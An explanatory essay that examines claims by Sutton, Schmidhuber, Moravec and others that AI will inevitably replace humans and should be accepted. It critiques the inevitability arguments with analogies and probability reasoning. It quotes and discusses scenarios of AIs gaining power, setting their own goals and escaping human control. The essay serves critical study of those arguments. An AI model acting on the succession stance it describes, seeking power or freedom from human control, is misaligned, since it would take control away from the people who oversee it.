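# Arguments that AI will inevitably replace humans and should be accepted: what researchers and founders have claimed since 2014

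## What an inevitability argument for AI succession claims

AI succession is the idea that artificial intelligence, or humans who have merged with it, will replace present-day humans as the beings that hold power and shape the future. Roboticists were already writing about it in the 1980s. Since 2014, some well-known AI researchers and technology founders, including Richard Sutton, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, have said publicly that some form of succession is coming, and most of them have said or implied that nobody can prevent it. Several also say that people should welcome it, or at least accept it.

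Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". Schmidhuber, whose laboratories developed neural networks that Google, Apple and Amazon built on for their products, has made the same claim, saying "You cannot stop it."

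Sutton predicts that people will fail to stop a transfer of power, and his first reason is that no government or organization speaks for humanity as a whole. Schmidhuber made nearly the same point in *Governments and companies won't stop the AI race*, an op-ed about the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments. He wrote that there is no "we" that everyone can identify with, and that each great power will reason that if it holds back, a rival will go ahead. But in the op-ed he was predicting that people will fail to stop the research race, and a person could be quite sure that the race will go on while doubting that it ends with machines in charge.

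### Forecast, inevitability premise, acceptance step

The full argument has three parts, which people who make it seldom separate clearly. The first is a forecast that machines will surpass people, usually to the point of superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The second is the inevitability premise, that succession will happen whatever people choose to do. The third is the acceptance step, the inference that because succession will happen, we should welcome it or at least not resist it.

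Predicting an outcome does not imply that people cannot prevent it. An engineer can predict that a river will top its banks on Thursday without claiming that sandbags are useless, and many people who expect superintelligence want to delay it for that reason. The inevitability premise adds that prevention is impossible, so it needs a separate reason to think that every way of preventing the outcome would fail.

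A person can believe that AI succession is inevitable without welcoming it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who used to work at Google, comes close to that belief, without enthusiasm. MIT Sloan reported his view that stopping AI development might be rational but that expecting it to happen is naive, because Google will compete with Microsoft and the United States with China. An employee of a large AI lab sounded more resigned in Ruxandra Teslo's essay *Handing over humanity* (2026). He told Teslo that superintelligence was something "we cannot stop at this point" and that he could see no outcome afterwards except permanent rule by an AI, with luck a kind one. He added that this was not the outcome he preferred.

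People can also argue that AI should replace humans without claiming that it inevitably will. In September 2025, Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in New York on building a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a speech in which Faggella compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness. He wondered whether people should let AI carry the flame if it could take it further. This is an argument about whether replacement would be good, and it assumes that people have a choice.

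Sutton mostly separates the claim that succession will come from the claim that people should welcome it. He argued that it will come, told Patel that it could turn out well or badly, and made a separate plea to "think positively about it", citing the progress of science and the history of the universe. Others treat inevitability itself as a reason to welcome succession, though philosophers have several objections to that inference. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) describes a related shift, in which people defend the modest claim that some form of succession may one day happen and even be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the forms likely to arrive if nobody intervenes are good. Only the bolder claim would justify standing aside now. Kulveit also suspects that stories of inevitability spread because they comfort people who are building AI and know its dangers.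 That may well be so, but it doesn't settle whether succession is inevitable, a question Kulveit deliberately sets aside.

### Weak and strong inevitability

"You cannot stop it" is ambiguous in English, since "you" can mean one person or everybody.

Suppose a hundred boats fish the same bay, all taking equal catches, and the stock can survive the catch of sixty. If one skipper sees the collapse coming and stays in harbour, the other ninety-nine boats will still wipe out the fish, and the skipper will have lost a season's pay. The collapse is inevitable for that skipper acting alone, but the hundred together could prevent it with a quota that cut every catch by 40 per cent. By contrast, no agreement among governments could prevent a solar eclipse.

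An outcome is weakly inevitable if no person, company or state acting alone can prevent it, as with the fishery. It is strongly inevitable if no feasible joint action, such as a treaty or an industry agreement, could prevent it, as with the eclipse. Every strongly inevitable outcome is also weakly inevitable, but joint action could prevent some weakly inevitable outcomes.

Hinton and Schmidhuber both argue from rivalry, saying that if one firm or country holds back, another will go ahead. The rivals, like the skipper, face a coordination problem, in which all would gain by holding back together but each has reason to go ahead if others might. Taken alone, this argument supports only weak inevitability. An argument for strong inevitability must also show that the rivals could not strike a deal, could not check that the others were keeping it, or would gain so much by cheating that it would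 collapse. Much therefore depends on what counts as "feasible". If a fishery's fleets are certain to cheat on any quota, its case is closer to strong inevitability, like the eclipse, than it looks.

Unlike the Moon, the bay is affected by what people believe. If all hundred skippers decide that the collapse is certain and each goes out to catch what is left, they cause it. Similarly, anyone who persuades AI developers that succession is strongly inevitable, when it is only weakly so, removes one of the things that might have prevented it.

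Sutton expects researchers to work out intelligence "eventually", and the most intelligent things to gain power "over time". He sets no deadline, so a fifty-year moratorium would not be evidence against his prediction, though it would matter a good deal to the people who lived out their lives under it. A claim that succession will happen by 2035 calls for different evidence and different plans than a claim that it will happen some day.

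### What people have meant by succession

At the drinks after Faggella's symposium, Samuel found guests who wanted different things. A researcher from a major AI company was content for no humans to survive, reasoning that the human spirit would in some sense live on in AI that had learned from human writing. A biologist hoped to merge humans, or at least a select group of them, with AI. Others wanted humanity to give rise to descendants who would leave it behind.

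Succession may mean human extinction. It may also mean loss of control, with humans alive but no longer making any large decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity as having been largely "in the driver's seat" in setting its own goals, a position it would give up in this case. The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined the result as a long, idyllic retirement. Robots would do all the work, and humans might live like animals in a nature preserve, or like pets, as The Futurist (1999) summarised his view. Succession may also mean a merger, in which humans join with AI, for instance through brain implants, and the successors are partly human. Émile Torres, a critic of all these projects, distinguishes in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) between people who want to become posthuman themselves and people who would let machines displace humanity "like an invasive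 species let loose on an island".

Replacement can also mean only that AI takes over people's tasks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) distinguishes the view that this will happen from the view that humanity will lose control of AI and perhaps die out. If machines did all the paid work but elected parliaments still directed them, this would not count as succession.

Evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for another, at least not without further premises. Take extinction through AI and loss of control. Extinct people control nothing, so extinction cannot be the likelier of the two, and it may be much the less likely:

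P(extinction) = P(loss of control) × P(extinction, given loss of control)

Someone who puts the chance that humans lose control at 50 per cent, and the chance that AI then kills them at 20 per cent, gets a 10 per cent chance of both. New evidence that humans will lose control raises the first number but may leave the second unchanged. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which humans lose control well before they are killed. The survivors of a world war live fairly pleasantly under the rule of two AI systems, which start to use up the living world, including humans, only once the economy can run without people. The story isn't evidence of how likely any of this is, but it shows that the killing requires an economy that can run without people, while the loss of control did not.

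Torres argues that posthumans would find ordinary humans useless and in the way, so ordinary humans would not last long, whatever the advocates of peaceful coexistence intend. This is a premise about what the successors would want. It could be right, but no amount of progress in AI or brain implants would establish it.

Sutton's prediction allows for either digital intelligence or augmented humans. That makes it easier to establish than a prediction of just one of them, but also less informative. If people with good brain implants end up running things, Sutton will have been right, even though nobody will have handed the world to a machine. How people should feel about his prediction depends a great deal on which outcome occurs.

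### Moravec and Minsky

Much of this thinking goes back to Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, described the succession as evolution. Human culture already exists partly outside human bodies, in libraries and computers, and machines do more each year to maintain it. Eventually they will handle their own upkeep, reproduction and improvement. Culture can then carry on without people, which Moravec called a "genetic takeover". The end of the book is in tension with this, because he wrote there that humans can choose goals and steadfastly pursue them, and that he had been arguing for one. A later paper, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), makes all three parts of the argument in two paragraphs. It calls intelligent machines, "barring cataclysms", a "near-term inevitability", because each advance would bring its makers and users wealth and an edge over competitors.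 That is an argument from incentives, so it supports the weak kind. Moravec called only the machines inevitable, and wrote that they *could* "displace us from existence". He was less alarmed than many, since he considered them "our progeny", for whom humanity ought to "bow out" when it had nothing left to contribute. He had similarly told Wired in 1995, in remarks preserved on Elon University's *Superhumanism* page, that robots would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults. According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Sutton has since used the phrase "displace us from existence" while arguing that people should not resist.

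In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, a 1994 essay for Scientific American, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, noted that better medicine had lengthened the average life but not the maximum, which seemed to be about 115 years. People who wanted to live longer would have to replace their organs as they wore out, and eventually their brains. Because a brain transplant would lose the patient's knowledge, Minsky proposed copying the function of each part of the brain instead. He calculated that a million construction machines, each building a thousand parts a second, could make a trillion parts in minutes (about seventeen). People would thereby turn themselves into machines, and he saw little sense in dividing the result into "us" and "them". He answered the title's question, "Yes, but they will be our children," and credited Moravec for the image. Minsky's heirs are largely people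 with new parts, however, while Moravec's are a separate line that people bring up and then make way for. Minsky expected people to want this change but did not argue that it was impossible to prevent. To his amazement, at least three quarters of the audiences he polled informally seemed to feel that human lives were already too long.

### Four questions to put to each speaker

Moravec and Minsky used the same image for different predictions, on different grounds. Four questions keep claims of this sort apart.

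1. What exactly does the speaker call inevitable? It might be continued research, superintelligence, loss of control, extinction or a merge.
2. What reasons does the speaker give? Some people argue for inevitability and others only assert it.
3. Do those reasons support weak or strong inevitability?
4. Does the speaker offer a separate reason to think the outcome good?

A quick way to answer the last question is to remove every sentence about what nobody can stop and see whether any case for welcoming succession remains. Moravec's paper would still contain the argument that the machines would be humanity's descendants and its best chance of a long future, but all that would remain of what the lab employee told Teslo is the thought that everyone dying would be worse.

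## Richard Sutton's four-step argument

Sutton expects AI to take over from humans, but he thinks rather little of the AI that most people now use. In the 1980s he and his collaborator Andrew Barto made reinforcement learning a well-defined branch of machine learning, and he still holds that a mind gets its knowledge by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, get most of their knowledge from text that people wrote. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia, he called their command of language an amazing breakthrough and estimated that it makes up a fifth or a quarter of intelligence. That July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton had left Keen, the AI company of the games programmer John Carmack. Sutton's new company,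 Oak Lab, aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. As Sutton argues it, his forecast of succession depends on somebody succeeding at roughly what Oak Lab is attempting, not on chatbots getting steadily better.

### What he has called inevitable since 2015

Sutton had an outline of the argument by 3 January 2015. He spoke that day at a closed meeting whose participants included Elon Musk and the founders of the AI company DeepMind, according to the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). In his slides, *Creating Human-level AI*, he asked whether AI, if it is possible, will "eventually, inevitably happen", and answered "Very probably, say 90%".

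In 2023, Sutton appeared with Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google at a session in Toronto. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton said people would inevitably augment themselves through technology, suggested that AIs might one day assert their place as our "successors", and proposed that humans should not resist their rise. Rifat also says the speakers agreed that history is full of unforeseen downturns and that individual decisions can therefore matter. Sutton gave a talk titled "AI Succession" in Shanghai the same year.

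The Turing Award brought him bigger audiences. His first large public talk after receiving it was a keynote in Edmonton, which the research institute Amii published as *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). In Singapore that June, he said that "AI is the inevitable next step in the development of the universe" and that the outcome would be an "unalloyed good", according to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). On 11 September, he presented his four steps as the principles of realistic forecasting about AI at a conference on the Bund in Shanghai, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). He set them out for Patel later that month.

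In February 2026 Sutton spoke at the University of California, Los Angeles. In the abstract of *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), he wrote that people can see AI as the universe's "inevitable next big step", and that if they do, they should embrace it. He did not make clear whether they should embrace it because it is inevitable or because it is the universe's next big step. In July he returned to Shanghai for the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, where he borrowed Victor Hugo's line about the power of an idea whose time has come. According to Jin (金, 2026), in *强化学习之父*, the idea was that machines should learn from experience instead of from human data. Sutton added that neither superintelligence nor the age of augmented humans had arrived yet.

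Over eleven years, Sutton has used "inevitable", or similar wording, to describe human-level AI, human augmentation, AI in general, succession and a research method. His four-step argument is about succession.

### The four steps

He got through them with Patel in about ninety seconds.

1. No government or organization gives humanity a unified point of view, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
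2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton said that all four steps "seem clear and sure to happen", and that together they make succession "sort of inevitable". He gave no reasons for any of them and didn't have to, because Patel agreed with all four straight away.

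Sutton's other talks fill some of the gaps. The best support for the lack of a common authority comes from his 2015 slides, where he wrote that nobody was likely to resist, forbid or control the push towards superhuman AI, because there is "too much value, too many independent actors". This is the argument from rivalry again, and by itself it supports only weak inevitability. States can make a treaty without a world government, so a person could accept everything Sutton says here and still think that the independent actors might reach an agreement.

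Sutton also campaigns against the kind of common authority that he says does not exist. NUS quotes him urging his Singapore audience to "resist the calls for centralised control", because he fears that such authorities would abuse their power or obstruct ordinary life. He may be right about that, but he is predicting that no common authority will form while asking people to help prevent one, so he is describing a political dispute in which he has taken a side. He wants "decentralized cooperation" instead, and an agreement among rival countries to hold back seems a fair example of it.

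Sutton offers hardly any support for the step about power. In Shanghai he spoke of the natural flow of power to the most intelligent agents, which restates the claim. Agüera y Arcas had already objected in Toronto to thinking about intelligence in terms of dominance. The step also contains the word "inevitable", so the conclusion's inevitability comes partly from a premise he hasn't defended.

The argument also has a gap, because the most intelligent things could gain some power, even a lot, without taking over. In 2015 Sutton wrote that conventional humans would inevitably be "less important". When an interviewer at Sequoia asked in 2026 whether humans would become irrelevant if Oak Lab succeeded, he replied, "I don't think that's true at all". The two remarks are compatible, though he made the second to investors while starting a company. Humans would have been succeeded at some point between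 becoming less important and becoming irrelevant, but he hasn't said where that point is.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose that each step has a 90 per cent chance of being true, and that the steps are independent, meaning that finding out about one tells you nothing about the others. The chance that all four are true is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

A conclusion with a 66 per cent chance of being true is likely, but not inevitable. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, you would need to be about 98.7 per cent confident in each step (the fourth root of 0.95). That is a lot of confidence to have in four separate claims about the long-run future of science and politics.

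The steps are probably not independent, though. A nuclear war that ended AI research would stop people from both understanding intelligence and surpassing it. Researchers who understood intelligence well enough to build it would also be well placed to improve on it. Links like these raise the chance that all four steps hold. If the steps were always either all true or all false, that chance would be 90 per cent, the same as for each step alone.

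Other links between the steps could lower the total. Governments would have more reason to set up a common authority as superintelligence looked closer, so technical progress might make Sutton's premise about politics false. If no two steps could fail together, the total would be 60 per cent. The total can therefore be anywhere from 60 to 90 per cent, depending on how the steps are linked, but it can't be higher than the probability of the least likely step.

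A better reply for Sutton would be that the product is the chance that all his premises are true, and succession might happen even if one of them is false. A world government could decide to hand power to machines, or AIs no smarter than people could gain power through sheer numbers. If the four steps do imply succession, 66 per cent is a minimum, and someone who finds enough other routes plausible could reasonably estimate 95 per cent. They would have to argue for those routes separately, because Sutton's argument doesn't include them.

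In 2015 Sutton gave a 90 per cent chance that human-level and superhuman AI would happen at all, a figure that didn't cover who would then hold power. If he was also 90 per cent sure that power would follow, he should have put succession by this route at about 81 per cent. Ten years later he said the steps were "sure to happen", but he didn't tell Patel why he was no longer in doubt.

### Whether researchers will work out intelligence

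Sutton reasoned in 2015 that if people are biological machines, then people will eventually reverse-engineer them. Most scientists would accept that people are biological machines, and it follows that intelligence has a mechanism somebody could perhaps understand. Sutton's conclusion also assumes that somebody eventually will.

A remark by Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder at Oak Lab, might seem to count against this. He told Sequoia that two equally complex systems can't model each other because neither has room for the other. He was explaining why no single AI could learn everything, but the same reasoning suggests that a human brain can't hold a complete model of a human brain.

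Sutton would probably answer that nobody needs a complete model. He distinguishes the principles by which a mind learns, which he thinks are few and general, from the vast amount it has learned. Hu (胡, 2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* that Sutton told a Shanghai audience to look for the principles and let the machine discover the details. Similarly, biologists understand natural selection without being able to list every species.

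The evidence of progress is mixed, and much of it comes from Sutton himself. On the 2015 slides, he extrapolated the trend in computer Go, a board game then thought very hard for machines, and predicted a computer world champion in 2025. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. But Go has fixed rules that programmers can supply, and Sutton told Sequoia that nothing in the field yet learns its own model of the world and then plans with it. Javed immediately narrowed that claim to models built from concepts the machine found for itself. In an interview for Mitchell's *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the history of the field, Sutton said researchers had always known that machines must learn good representations, ways of describing a problem that make the next thing easy to learn, but in his view they still don't know how some forty years later.

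In 2015 Sutton gave human-level AI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, a 50 per cent chance by 2040, and a 10 per cent chance of never arriving. In July 2026, according to *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？* (Jin 金, 2026), he gave people a 10 per cent chance of understanding intelligence deeply by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by 2040. The two forecasts are about nearly the same event, because in 2015 he defined human-level AI as what people create once they understand intelligence well enough.

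Sutton's estimate for 2030 fell from 25 to 10 per cent over eleven and a half years, a smaller drop than the passing of time alone would have produced. If his original 25 per cent is spread evenly over the fifteen years to 2030, about 19 points of it had expired by July 2026. Rescaling what was left gives roughly 7 per cent by 2030 and 38 per cent by 2040. His actual figures were 10 and 50, so he had become somewhat more confident, though he was still far from certain about any particular decade.

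Succession may not depend on this step, because developers could build something superhuman without understanding how it works. Sutton complained to Patel that large language models are "so uncontrolled, so unknown" that they are a poor way to do science. If such a system passed human level, his premise about understanding would be false, and machines might gain power anyway. That would leave his forecast intact but might remove his main reason for welcoming succession.

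### Whether they will go past human level

In his 2015 slides, Sutton argues that designers can improve on evolution, asking, "How could there not be something we can improve?" Evolution can keep a change only if the creatures that carry it survive, so a species can get stuck at a local minimum, a design that no small change improves. A designer can scrap the design and start again, use materials that no animal grows, and try things far faster than biology does.

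This is a strong case against the human brain being the best possible thinking machine, because it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had reached the limit of intelligence in humans. But a machine that thought like a person and was 5 per cent quicker would also satisfy "something we can improve". Superintelligence would have to exceed human intelligence by much more than that, and the argument doesn't establish how far above the human level intelligence can go.

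Some of what Sutton told Patel earlier in the interview helps more. A digital mind with extra computing power could use it to become more capable, or to send a copy of itself to learn something on the other side of the planet and report back. A thousand copies of one good engineer, pooling what they learned, would probably outdo any single engineer even if no copy was smarter than the original. Sutton thought this would be very powerful, but also harder than people imagine. Whatever a mind takes in from its copies could contain viruses or hidden goals, and he warned that "you can lose your mind this way". Nobody knows how much that danger would slow progress.

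Patel argued that there are levels above superhuman, since AlphaGo was already superhuman and its successor AlphaZero would beat it every time. Sutton replied that AlphaZero improved by dropping human knowledge and learning only from experience, which was a point about research methods. Asked about a minute earlier what follows human-level AI, he had said "Then we're done", but it would be unfair to take that as doubt about superintelligence, which he went on to predict. Patel's example supports this step better than anything Sutton said when he stated it. Still, a Go program can play millions of games and learn at once who won, which isn't possible when running a company or a country.

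Developers might be able to go beyond human-level AI without wanting to. Sutton argued in 2015 that economic incentives were "pushing inexorably towards human and super-human AI". This step relies on the claim that independent actors can't agree to stop. An agreement that capped AI at human level would defeat this step and weaken the one about politics, which is another reason not to treat the four steps as independent.

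### Machines or augmented people

Sutton's conclusion covers succession either to AI or to "AI-enabled, augmented humans", so it can be more probable than either outcome alone. Someone who gives machines a 50 per cent chance of ending up in charge and augmented people a 35 per cent chance can give Sutton's prediction 85 per cent.

Sutton's forecast is also hard to disprove because he hasn't said how much augmentation makes someone a successor. In Toronto he called it inevitable that people would extend their abilities through technology, which, read broadly, they have done since spectacles were invented. A prime minister who put every decision to an AI adviser would be AI-enabled, so succession might mean the same sort of people holding the same offices with better software. His forecast could count as correct even if safety researchers succeeded completely and every superintelligent system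 did what its human owners wanted. Almost the only futures that would clearly prove him wrong are ones where people give up the technology or a catastrophe ends it.

A stricter definition, such as one limited to people whose thinking mostly happens in implanted hardware, would make the prediction much more informative. The prediction would also need its own argument, since progress in AI doesn't show that anyone can build the implants.

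### His case for welcoming it

Much of what Sutton said in the interview does not depend on his claims about what is inevitable. He told Patel that people have tried for thousands of years to understand themselves and to think better, and that understanding intelligence would be a great success for science and the humanities. He told Mitchell, more simply, that the more intelligence there is in the world, the better the world will be.

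His more ambitious reason rests on the difference between replication and design. Humans, animals and plants are replicators, which copy themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents, for example, can produce an intelligent child while knowing almost nothing about intelligence. Buildings and machines are designed, so their makers understand them and can change them deliberately and quickly. AI would be the first designed thing that can itself design things. AIs would design further AIs, and design might eventually replace replication altogether.

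Sutton places this change among "the four great stages of the universe", in which dust gives rise to stars, stars make planets, planets can give rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed entities. He thinks people should be proud to have a part in it. The 2015 slides already had a version of this, a timeline running from the big bang through DNA, language and computers, in which an "Age of Replicators" gives way to an "Age of Design".

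The history may be sound, but it doesn't show that each stage is better than the last, since a star burning up its planets is also a stage in a process. Sutton invites people to step aside from being human and take the point of view of the universe, but the universe has no preference among designed things, living things and dust. The pride he recommends has to come from human values, such as curiosity and the love of making things, and other human values might weigh against it.

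His account of design also fits awkwardly with his own plan for building AI. He says design is an advance because designers understand what they have made. Yet he wants researchers to design only general learning principles and let computation and experience determine the rest. They would understand how the machine learns, but they might understand the knowledge and goals it acquired no better than parents understand those of a grown child. He also told Sequoia that he expects people to copy a trained robot instead of teaching each new one from scratch, because digital minds are easy to copy, and this would be replication on a larger scale than any animal has managed.

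The 2015 slides also make a separate, more practical argument. Sutton defined a slave as someone who works for another unwillingly and would stop if nobody forced them. He wrote that slavery is wrong and doesn't work in the long run: "If we make super-intelligent slaves, then we will have super-intelligent adversaries". He concluded that people should share power with AIs and set up legal and political mechanisms to make the sharing go well. This argument depends on AIs having wills of their own that their owners override, whether or not succession is inevitable. By his definition, an AI that wanted to do its work would not be a slave, so the argument is much weaker if developers can reliably build such AIs. In Toronto he questioned whether developers should insist on building them, since he thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones.

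### Patel's objections

Patel accepted the four steps and the conclusion but still didn't think people should relax. Sutton had suggested treating AIs as offspring. Patel answered that kinship isn't much comfort, because the Nazis were human too. If people learned the next generation would be Nazis, they would worry about handing it power, whoever its parents were.

Sutton replied that most people have little influence anyway, since they don't decide who controls the atom bombs and barely control their own governments. He added that people's feelings about change depend on how they rate the present, which he rates as "pretty bad". This is a weak answer to Patel. If most people have little say, that could just as well be a reason to give them more. It also doesn't show that they would lose nothing under AI rule, since even a government that mostly ignores its citizens usually needs them to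 work and pay taxes.

Patel then pointed out that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes. A Russian who thought, correctly, that the tsar was governing badly would still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer before supporting it. A poor present makes change in general more attractive, but it isn't evidence that a particular change would be an improvement. Sutton largely conceded this. He said people should try to make the future good, but without feeling entitled because they were here first. He thought it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future develop as one person wants, and recommended that people work on local goals they can control, such as their families. This is sensible advice for most people, but less obviously so for AI researchers, whose local goals may decide the global outcome.

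For his last objection, Patel used Sutton's own analogy of parents and children. He said that good parents don't plan a child's career but do try to raise someone honest who would refuse to take part in something harmful, and that people could aim for the same in AI. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values on which everyone could agree. Patel said probably not, but that this has never stopped parents from teaching their children values. Sutton didn't dispute this, but said that children will always come up with values that seem strange to their parents. That is true, but parents don't lose their right to vote when it happens.

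In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought much of what Sutton said about language models was confused, but agreed with him that people should choose carefully which future to steer towards. Mowshowitz rejected the assumption that AI is in charge in every future they could choose, along with the assumption that humans will always fail to coordinate.

### "It's our choice"

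Sutton told Patel in the interview that "it's our choice" whether to celebrate AIs as our offspring or to be horrified because they aren't us. People could have this choice of attitude even if succession is inevitable, just as they have some choice about how to feel about growing old.

Later he said that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point. This is much harder to reconcile with his forecast, because people do something voluntarily only if they could have refused, and refusing would change nothing if succession will happen whatever they choose.

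Sutton may have meant that each person could refuse individually, by declining an implant or living without AI. But he also argues that power goes to the most intelligent, so people who refused would lose influence to everyone who hadn't, and refusing wouldn't protect them from being succeeded. Similarly, a shopkeeper can choose not to sell online and still lose customers to online shops.

Sutton may mean that succession will happen because enough people will choose it, some from curiosity and others for money. This reading fits more of what he has said than the alternative does. It would explain the "sort of" in "sort of inevitable", and why the Toronto speakers could agree that individual decisions matter. It would also make his claim a prediction about human choices, which is weaker than the inevitability premise because people could prove it wrong by choosing differently. If most people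 voted for a treaty to stop short of superintelligence, that would be a voluntary decision about the future, although Sutton would presumably object to it as centralised control.

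## Jürgen Schmidhuber on AI spreading through the galaxy

Sutton leaves open whether machines or augmented people will end up in charge. Schmidhuber expects machines to be in charge and most of them to leave Earth. Since at least 2012, he has told audiences that self-improving AIs will set their own goals, go where the raw materials are and spread through the galaxy, while humans remain on Earth with little say in what the AIs do.

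Jürgen Schmidhuber works at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, and at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia. According to his speaker's biography for ICLR (2026), a machine learning conference, his main goal since he was 15 has been to build an AI smarter than himself and then retire. He is best known for long short-term memory (LSTM), which he and his student Sepp Hochreiter published in 1997. LSTM is a type of neural network, a system of simple connected units that learns by strengthening some connections and weakening others. Earlier networks for sequences such as speech struggled to learn how the start of a sequence affected its end, because the error signal they learned from shrank or grew uncontrollably as it passed back through the sequence. LSTM largely fixed this. By 2017, Schmidhuber wrote in *Falling Walls*, an essay for Scientific American, Facebook was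 using it for 4.5 billion translations a day.

### What he has said since 2012

In a Lausanne talk, *When creative machines overtake man* (Schmidhuber, 2012), he said his daughters would spend much of their lives in a world where the smartest things were not human. He advised listeners to see humankind as "a stepping stone (not the last one)" towards greater complexity, and to be content with that.

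At a WIRED event in 2016, Schmidhuber predicted that there would be trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt in 2050 and that AI would colonise the galaxy "a few million years later", according to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*. The article's headline therefore misdates the colonisation he predicted. "Humans are not going to play a big role there, but that's ok," he said.

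Schmidhuber told the AI for Good Global Summit in June 2017, "We are not going to stay the crown of creation, that's clear," according to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017). By then he expected AI to take only a few hundred thousand years to cover the galaxy. Since the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, AI would have to spread at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light. In another interview from 2017, BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the interviewer asked whether superintelligence might be dangerous, and whether people could or should slow down. Schmidhuber said there was no need to be afraid, but didn't answer the question about slowing down.

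Schmidhuber also doesn't think people can keep their place by merging with machines. He wrote in *Falling Walls* that uploaded human minds would have to change "beyond recognition" to compete with AIs.

In May 2023 Schmidhuber told the Guardian that nobody could stop AI. At an event in Spain, published as *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, 2024), he described AIs spreading through the solar system, the galaxy and the visible universe, and added, "that's what's going to happen". He gave another interview to the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in January 2025, according to getAbstract's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2025). In May 2026 he told an audience in Rovinj, Croatia, that humanity might be the beginning of the evolution of intelligence and not its final stage, according to Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT* (2026). That summer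 he told Der Spiegel (2026) that the only limits on AIs that build better AIs were the speed of light and the available computing power.

The second limit is less like a law of physics than the first, because people make computer chips in factories, which governments can regulate.

Schmidhuber isn't predicting human extinction. In 2024 he expected people to go on inventing "luxury jobs", his term for work such as journalism or video blogging that humans could survive without. He clearly expects humans to have no control over what happens in the rest of the galaxy, but he is much vaguer about who would be in control on Earth.

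### Where the matter and energy are

Schmidhuber's main argument is about resources. Building more and bigger AIs takes matter and energy, and nearly all of both lie off Earth. He says in *Falling Walls* that the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, which is correct. From the Sun, the Earth looks like a disc of radius *r*, about 6,400 kilometres, on an imaginary sphere of radius *d*, about 150 million kilometres. Its share of the light is therefore

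πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or roughly one part in 2.2 billion. Space is hostile to humans but suits a well-designed robot, so an AI that wanted to grow would have good reason to go there.

He also argues in *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (Schmidhuber, 2022) that AIs that don't go where the resources are will have no impact, because the ones that do will outbuild them. This selection effect strengthens his case considerably, because a single expanding line of machines would be enough to fill the galaxy even if most AIs were happy to stay on Earth.

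The argument is weaker for matter than for energy, at least at first. The asteroid belt contains less than a thousandth of the Earth's mass, although its rock takes little energy to move because it comes in small pieces with weak gravity. For an AI that simply needed a lot of rock and metal, the nearest large supply would be the Earth itself.

The date of 2050 looks very ambitious. The number of factories would have to double about forty times to go from one to a trillion (2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion). If the first one opened in 2040, the number would have to double every three months. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one participant estimated that going from a working humanoid robot to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable ones would take 10 to 20 years. Self-replicating factories might grow much faster, but people or their robots have to build the first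 one. Schmidhuber said in 2024 that no robot could come to your house and fix the wiring. He could still be right that AI will spread through the galaxy, even if his date is wrong by a century.

A bigger problem is that resources in space explain where AIs might go, but not whether anyone will build them or leave them free to go. Similarly, oil under the North Sea explains where the rigs are, but not why the British and Norwegian governments issued licences to drill.

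Schmidhuber does have a reason to think people will leave AIs free. He said in 2024 that AIs without the freedom to set their own goals won't become as smart as AIs that have it. If so, a developer who kept control would fall behind one who didn't. This seems plausible for learning, since a machine that chooses its own experiments can investigate what it doesn't yet understand. But choosing experiments is a much smaller freedom than choosing what to do with the solar system. In the same talk he described an artificial chemist that proposes new ways to take carbon dioxide out of the air. It can suggest any reaction, but its owners still decide what the research is for and whether to pay for it. To show that AIs will pursue their own goals in the asteroid belt, Schmidhuber would need to show that the freedom to choose experiments isn't enough to make a machine competitive.

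### Why he thinks nobody will stop it

His second argument, which he made to the Guardian, is that countries have different goals, so some won't join a moratorium. In Spain he repeated the argument about rivalry from his op-ed and added that people have "8 billion different opinions" about what is good for them.

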